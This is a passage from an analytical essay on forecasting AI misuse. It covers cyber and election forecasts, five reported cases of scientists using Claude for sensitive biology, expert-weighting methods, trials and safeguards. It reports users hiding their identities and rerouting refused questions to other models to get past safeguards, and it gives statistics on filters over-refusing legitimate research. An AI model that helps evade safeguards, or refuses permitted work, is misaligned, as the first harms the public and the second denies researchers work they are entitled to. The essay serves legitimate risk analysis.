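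People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the operations Anthropic described, so the literal forecast about full automation has not failed. But someone reading the NCSC's forecast in 2025 would have concluded that advanced attacks would continue to require experts at most stages, which underestimated how quickly that would change. The agency's January 2024 assessment made a similar underestimate. In it, the agency expected that AI would not help novice attackers move from one computer to others inside a victim's network over the next two years. That period ended in January 2026, around the time Anthropic began to record lone operators running campaigns that it said would have needed many skilled people a year before.

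Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic and CrowdStrike also have commercial reasons to emphasise the danger. But a few well-documented cases are enough to show what attackers can do.

Officials have since made forecasts with later deadlines. The NCSC's November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief*, warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's chief executive had also said that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. It is too early to judge either forecast.

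### Elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many experts expected AI to disrupt them. In a World Economic Forum survey published that January, about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the organisers named AI as one reason. The NCSC noted in its 2023 annual review that the next British general election would be the first since significant advances in AI (summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2024).

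People used AI to deceive voters, but on a smaller scale than many had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in the British election of July 2024. They found no evidence that these had changed the result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They added that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

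Such studies can count fakes but can't show how people would have voted without them, so a forecast that AI would swing elections is hard to refute. The lack of evidence counts mainly against large effects. Polls would probably have picked up a fake that moved a national vote by several points, but not one that moved it by a tenth of a point.

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become a normal campaign tool. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cited a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. This implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such advertisements in 2024, so almost any serious use would have produced a very large multiple. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

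The amount spent is also a poor measure of deception. Fortune reported in October 2026 that some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others used deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-assisted videos, more than 70% of which did not disclose the use of AI.

Predictions in 2024 that AI-generated material would flood election campaigns were about two years early, at least for the United States. No good evidence supports the prediction that it would decide major elections that year. The 2026 figures don't support it either, because they measure what campaigns spent, not whether the material persuaded anyone. Much of the early concern was also about foreign governments and anonymous hoaxers, whereas the 2026 spending came from domestic political groups.

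### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report also described five people or groups who had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own platform before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | Claude's part | An innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
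| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade immunity better | Safeguards blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research papers | Such work can help develop vaccines |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Two weaker models helped with planning and data analysis | It could help identify dangerous natural strains |
| How relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken a virus |
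| A collection of toxins from venomous animals | Claude helped build the collection and software to optimise them | The stated aim was new medicines |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Claude helped write progress reports, which it kept vague on request | Most of the work was presented as medical |

The users were working scientists who all reached Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it or through accounts that hid their identities. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform they used regained access within days of a ban, then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models.

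The cases show that trained scientists, some of them linked to states, want to use the best American models for sensitive work and will evade controls to do so, but not that anyone was developing a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it did not claim the researchers intended harm, and that it did not take the cases as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying it was impossible to tell what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

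Koblentz also thought that the effort to avoid detection could be a sign of a state weapons programme, or of ordinary scientists in a blocked country hiding their location just to get the tools that their foreign colleagues have. The Soviet programme employed thousands of scientists who believed that their work was defensive or basic research, so an innocent purpose in a grant application proves little. But analysts who treated concealment in Iraq as proof of weapons were wrong.

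The cases also don't show how much AI helped, because nobody compared these users with similar scientists who had no AI. Anthropic judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher limited assistance, mostly clerical work in data analysis and study design. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but the application may still be rejected.

The five cases can't show how common misuse is either, since Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found. In a separate search of 30 days of use linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could detect only misuse of its own models that its investigators recognised. A company that looks harder will find more cases even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

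Most forecasts about AI and biology have concerned beginners. The Active Site trial and the survey about it dealt with beginners, and Anthropic says it designed its main biological safeguard chiefly to keep them away from known weapons. However, none of the five cases involved a beginner. Beginners may rarely try, the safeguards may stop them early, or Anthropic may have left such cases out because it wanted to report new kinds of activity. The cases therefore neither confirm nor contradict the forecasts about beginners, but they suggest that assessors have paid too little attention to trained scientists.

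Some expert opinions on biological misuse will always be hard to score. In a survey reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. No observable event would show whether the risk had risen "meaningfully".

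The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for 2028 are better in this respect, because they specify an event and a year. But if no human-caused epidemic of that size occurs in 2028, that will be even weaker evidence than the years without a major bioterrorist attack, favouring the 0.3% estimate over the 1.5% one by only 1.01 to 1. If one does occur, it will favour the 1.5% estimate by five to one, provided that investigators can establish that people caused it.

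## How AI misuse assessments can correct for bias

Many feared epidemics have failed to appear, and dividing every alarming estimate by a fixed number, such as ten, can seem like a modest correction compared with past errors. The highest vCJD projection made in 2000 was 764 times the toll so far, and Britain's planning figure for deaths in the 2009 influenza pandemic was 142 times the number recorded.

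A tenfold discount would have made one of WHO's best HIV forecasts far too low. In 1991 WHO projected that 40 million people would have caught the virus by 2000, and current estimates imply 41 million to 43 million. The discounted forecast would have been 4 million, less than half the number of people WHO thought already had HIV in 1991. The discount would also have worsened forecasts of AI ability. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, which the discount would have cut to 0.23%.

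Dividing expert estimates by ten fails even for vCJD, which seems to justify the discount. In late 2001 Valleron's team predicted about 205 deaths, which was 15% too high. Dividing that by ten gives about 20, but roughly 100 people had already died. The largest vCJD and influenza figures were upper limits and planning scenarios, so a discount based on them corrects for the mistake of reading them as predictions. A central estimate doesn't need that correction. A known discount would also be easy to defeat, because an agency that expected readers to divide its estimate by ten could multiply it by ten first.

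Little's correction of forecasts about American democracy worked because he had 69 similar events with known outcomes, and could adjust high and low probabilities by different amounts. Nobody has a set of resolved forecasts about AI-enabled epidemics. But assessors have evidence about parts of the risk, and can correct their estimate of each part separately.

### One correction for each link

The expected harm from one kind of attack depends on how many people try it, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does:

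expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success without AI × uplift × average deaths per success

Uplift is here the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. It depends on what the model can do and on how much of that ability reaches a real user:

uplift = 1 + (gain on written tasks × share of the gain that carries over into practice)

A gain of 200% means that AI triples people's success on paper. The numbers in the table are invented.

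| Link | First estimate | Corrected estimate | Reason for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ability: gain on written tasks | 200% | 600% | Tests of a newer model |
| Help to a real user: share that carries over | 100% | 25% | A laboratory trial |
| Willing actors: attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.5 | Misuse by a group that assessors had overlooked |
| Success: chance without AI | 10% | 4% | Failures of past programmes |
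| Harm: average deaths per success | 5,000 | 3,000 | An average replaces a severe scenario |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **300** | **150** | |

Uplift falls only slightly, from 3 to 2.5, because the model is more capable than the assessor thought but helps people less than its test scores suggested. The overall estimate halves, although one link in it triples and another falls by three-quarters.

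Correcting only some of the links would have been worse than correcting none. An assessor who looked only for exaggeration would lower the figures for carry-over, success and harm, and get 36 deaths a year, about a quarter of the corrected estimate. One who looked only for complacency would raise the figures for model ability and attempts, and get 1,750, nearly 12 times the corrected estimate. The GAO made a similar mistake in its review of AIDS forecasts when it searched mainly for missing cases.

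The evidence also points in different directions. Experts expected AI to match leading virologists years later than it did, which is a reason to raise estimates of model ability. But they also expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory with AI than did, so there is reason to lower estimates of how much AI helps them. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters also overestimated, on average, the effects of treatments in social-science experiments.

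Experts can overestimate the difficulty of one task in a link and underestimate the difficulty of another. Before the Active Site trial, its organisers thought cell culture would be hard for beginners because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Far more participants managed it than the organisers expected, even without AI, but far fewer than expected managed the other two core tasks.

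The number of willing actors is the hardest part of an assessment to correct, because companies find only the misuse they look for. Almost none of the cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved the company's most powerful models, so they are weak evidence of how many people would misuse those models. If companies published how many accounts they had searched and what they had searched for alongside their case counts, outsiders could tell whether a rise in cases came from more misuse or more searching.

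The total risk may not rise in proportion to the uplift either. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. That answer makes sense if the people AI helps account for about a quarter of the risk (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2), and the rest comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

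Multiplying links also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose a risk is the product of five independent links, each lognormally distributed with a one in twenty chance of being more than three times its central value. A planner who takes this high value for every link gets 3⁵, or 243, times the central estimate, but the chance of a risk that large is only about 1 in 8,500. The value with a one in twenty chance of being exceeded is about 12 times the central estimate. Hine's interviewees objected to Britain's figure of 65,000 influenza deaths because it combined high values in this way. Assessors should therefore take a severe scenario from the combined distribution and state its probability.

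### Recording forecasts and publishing three figures

Forecasts are most useful if people record them before the result is known. When the Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI, sceptics could have said they had expected this all along, and worried experts could have said they had never expected much from models of that age. The recorded forecasts show that most experts had expected a larger benefit. They also let each forecaster see which part of the estimate was wrong, because the survey asked separately about people with and without AI.

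An assessment should give a central estimate, an interval and a planning scenario, and keep them apart. For a rare attack, the central estimate should not be a number of deaths. In the invented example, the corrected figures imply about a 5% chance of a successful attack each year, so the median number of deaths is zero, which is accurate but useless to a planner. It would be better to publish something like this:

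- a 5% chance of a successful attack each year, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%
- an average of 3,000 deaths if an attack succeeds
- a planning scenario of 20,000 deaths, with a 0.2% chance each year

Britain's experience in 2009 supports this advice but doesn't prove it would work. Many people took the worst case of 65,000 deaths for a forecast. A published central estimate might have corrected that mistake, though newspapers would probably still have preferred the larger number.

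The interval should usually be wider than the experts first suggest. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a distribution that fits the errors in past projections of population and energy use. In that distribution, nearly half of outcomes fall more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 5% in a bell curve. Assessors of AI misuse have no obvious reason to expect their own intervals to be more reliable.

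If an agency deliberately reports a high figure because it thinks an underestimate would do more harm than an overestimate, it should state how much harm it assumed each would do. A hospital planner and a research funder may weigh the two errors differently. If they have the central estimate, the interval and the assumed harms, each can choose a figure that suits their decision, and neither will add a margin of caution without knowing that the agency has already added one.

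### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Governments usually choose advisers by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy, using 123 specialists in six workshops on health, ecology and biosecurity. The participants rated one another's expertise, then answered factual questions in their own fields. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, even when they had only just met, but no correlation between a person's rating and accuracy was statistically significant.

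The workshops were too small to rule out a moderate link between how well regarded people were and how accurate they were. With 20 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and in five of the six workshops the better-regarded people were at least slightly more accurate by the end. Discussion helped more reliably, as average accuracy improved in every workshop after people saw and discussed one another's answers. The group average was usually at least as accurate as the most highly regarded member.

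Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their performance on a test rather than by reputation. Experts give ranges for the quantities being assessed and for ten or more calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst can check. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy (how well the stated probabilities fit the true answers) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges are), then multiplies the two scores to determine the expert's weight.

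Suppose one expert scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.02 and 2. The second gives much narrower ranges, but the true value often falls outside them. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.40 and 0.04, so the first expert gets 91% of the weight and the second 9%. With equal weighting, each would get half.

Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 panels, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined answers. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 panels. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts. Those differences matter because about three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test, but most panels had at least one or two who passed.

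On the questions held back for testing, performance weighting scored slightly worse than equal weighting on statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54) but better overall, because its ranges were narrower. Ranges for new threats are often too narrow, so a government might reasonably prefer the wider ones that equal weighting produces. Cooke also invented the method, and other forecasting researchers still defend simple averages.

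An easier improvement is to combine experts' distributions instead of averaging the ends of their ranges. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Combining the distributions with equal weights puts half the probability near each expert's answer, so the disagreement stays visible. In the 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians produced errors about 1.3 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted combination. This method requires whole distributions from the experts but no calibration questions.

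Good calibration questions for AI misuse are still scarce, but some now exist. The forecasts of the Active Site trial can provide questions about what beginners can do in a laboratory, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has resolved questions about the pace of AI. An analyst should weight experts separately for each link. Virologists overestimated beginners more than other forecasters did, but that is no reason to ignore their judgment of whether a model's advice is sound. Accuracy on answerable questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on unanswerable ones, since in the tournament it had no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

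Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than a test of their forecasts. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of the risk converged after people learned the trial's result and saw one another's estimates. Some of that convergence may reflect learning, but forecasters who share the same evidence can also make the same mistake.

### Using benchmarks and trials together

Companies can run a benchmark on a new model in days, but benchmarks don't measure what people do with the model's answers. Laboratory trials measure this, but the models they test are old by the time the results appear. Comparing benchmark scores with trial results for the same generation of models gives a rough rate for converting one into the other.

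Zhang and colleagues found that mid-2025 AI models raised beginners' accuracy on written problems by about 250%. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of 42% on a typical laboratory task, so about a sixth of the written gain carried over to the laboratory. If a newer model raised written accuracy by 500%, the same share would imply a laboratory gain of about 84%.

This conversion is only a starting point. The laboratory ratio could have been anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, so the share that carries over could be anywhere from none to about two-thirds. The two studies also used different people and tasks. The share could rise with better models, because beginners often can't recognise bad advice and newer models give less of it. An analyst would need several pairs of studies to check whether the share is stable. Until then, the conversion mainly helps analysts avoid two simpler errors: treating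 a benchmark score as if all of it carried over, and treating a null result from 2025 as if it applied to the models of late 2026.

Any assessment should therefore name the models tested and the dates of the test. The claim "AI gives novices no significant advantage", for example, omits both. Hong and colleagues cautioned that their result might not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

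Trials should also report which effects they could have missed. The Active Site trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence against an effect of that size. Small studies can exclude even less. If none of n people succeeds, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

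A developer that reports no successes among ten testers has not shown that success is rare, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). With no successes among 100 testers, the limit is 3%.

### Righetti's proposals for regular trials

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, set out lessons from it for METR in February 2026. Companies could once rule out some dangers by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat the experts on most of those benchmarks, so the scores can no longer rule out those dangers. A trial takes far longer than the days or weeks between the end of a model's training and its release.

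Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year and more often later. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. If a later trial found that AI raised beginners' success by 15 percentage points, people could now compare that with the first trial's result.

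Hammitt and Shlyakhter's work on the value of information gives another reason to think that governments will run too few trials. A trial is worth running only if its result might change a decision. Suppose officials would strengthen safeguards if AI more than tripled beginners' success rate. Advisers who are sure that AI multiplies the rate by between 1 and 2.5 will see no point in a trial, because no result they consider possible would change the policy. Advisers with a more realistic range of 0.7 to 5 would see that a trial might change it. Overconfident experts therefore tend to undervalue the research that could correct them, although Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that this isn't true of every kind of decision.

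Waiting for the next trial is tolerable, Righetti argues, if a release is reversible. A company that keeps control of a model can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a problem, and a few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. He names three situations in which the argument breaks down:

- the company can't roll the release back
- the possible harm between trials is intolerably high
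- the next trial is too far away

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is the clearest example of a release that nobody can roll back, and theft of the weights would have the same effect. Even if a model stays on a company's computers, tightening the safeguards doesn't take back advice that users have already received. Twice-yearly trials might also be too slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. With a similar delay, a new trial every six months would leave officials relying on evidence six months to a year old.

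Righetti also wants researchers to begin piloting studies of experts now. The Active Site trial tested whether a novice could do laboratory work, but a team of specialists trying to design something new may be a greater danger. Such a team is harder to recruit, its success is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be hazardous. These studies are already needed. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this judgement depended on labour-intensive evaluations, and MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May.

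His last proposal is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters take months to develop, and a company that starts only after an alarming result will have to delay its model or release it with untested protection. Early use also gives developers time to reduce how many harmless questions their filters block. Companies should therefore decide separately when to start building safeguards and when they must be working reliably.

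### Safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

In 2025 two companies switched on safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May, partly because it wanted to refine the protections before it needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold for requiring the safeguards. The next month, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls High. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. One of OpenAI's staff wrote on social media that releasing the model without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune,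 2025).

The case for these decisions rests on the difference in costs. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. They are worth having if

p × 0.5 × $10 billion > $20 million

where p is the yearly chance of the attack without them. The threshold is 0.4%. A company that puts the chance at 1% should add the safeguards, even though it thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing would have happened that year.

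For this reason, the decision also can't serve as an estimate of the risk. It shows at most that the company thought p was above its threshold, and two companies with the same estimate could act differently if they valued the costs differently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this distinction when he said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

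The Active Site trial, whose participants could use Claude Opus 4 models, later found no significant benefit on the main outcome. The trial could not exclude a moderate benefit and did not test experts, so it does not show that Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 were a false alarm. Anthropic also had to decide nine months before the results came out, so a fair criticism would have to show that its assumptions about probabilities or consequences were unreasonable at the time.

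The rule has its own weakness. No study can rule out danger completely, so a company that keeps safeguards until one does will keep them forever. Anthropic didn't intend its protections for Opus 4 to be permanent, since it said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. A more precise rule would specify an effect size and a level of confidence. If a company required 95% confidence that AI less than triples success on a typical task, it could have relaxed safeguards against novices for mid-2025 models, because the upper limit of the Active Site estimate was 2.62. But it would have had to keep them if it required the same confidence that AI less than doubles success.

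AI refusals can block a large share of legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published biology, including one that resembled antivenom research, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

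Most of the refusals came from separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model declined 4%. Filters matter more as researchers give agents longer jobs, because a refusal at one step can stop the whole job. If each step had an independent 5% chance of refusal, a job with 20 steps would fail 64% of the time.

Many of the researchers behind this benchmark work for two biotechnology companies that want better access to AI. One researcher, Patrick Boyle, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". The researchers also designed the hazardous tasks to be hard to spot, and they accept that a cautious developer might have good reason to refuse some of the legitimate ones. The figures therefore don't measure how often models refuse by mistake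 in general. They are better evidence that filters react to a request's vocabulary, since models that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91).

A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily better at telling dangerous ones from safe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026) tested 19 models on identical prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It scored them on Youden's J, the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

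Developers can avoid some refusals of harmless biology questions. *BioTIER* (2026), which covered 52 models, found that refusals on the most dangerous topics could rise without more refusals across biology in general. Developers can also reduce the harm a mistaken refusal does. Fortune (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 receives a restricted biology question, it passes the user to a less powerful model and displays a notice. A researcher whose question was harmless still gets an answer, and knows that a stronger model might have given a better one.

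Anthropic has continued to add safeguards before it is sure it needs them. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post, the company judged that its Mythos and Fable 5 model had passed its threshold for helping with known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protections against both. The post proposes warning levels between the thresholds, so outsiders can see how close a model is to the next threshold and why a company acted early.

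Anthropic now also publishes estimates of the risk separately from its decisions about safeguards. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, assessed how much danger its models posed given their abilities and the protections in place, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of such reports. In August the company raised its rating of the biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. Applying a discount or multiplier to the models' test scores would not have corrected this omission. Because the first rating was on record, readers could see that it had been too low, but to measure the size of the error they would need each rating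 to come with a range of probabilities, as the NCSC's terms do.
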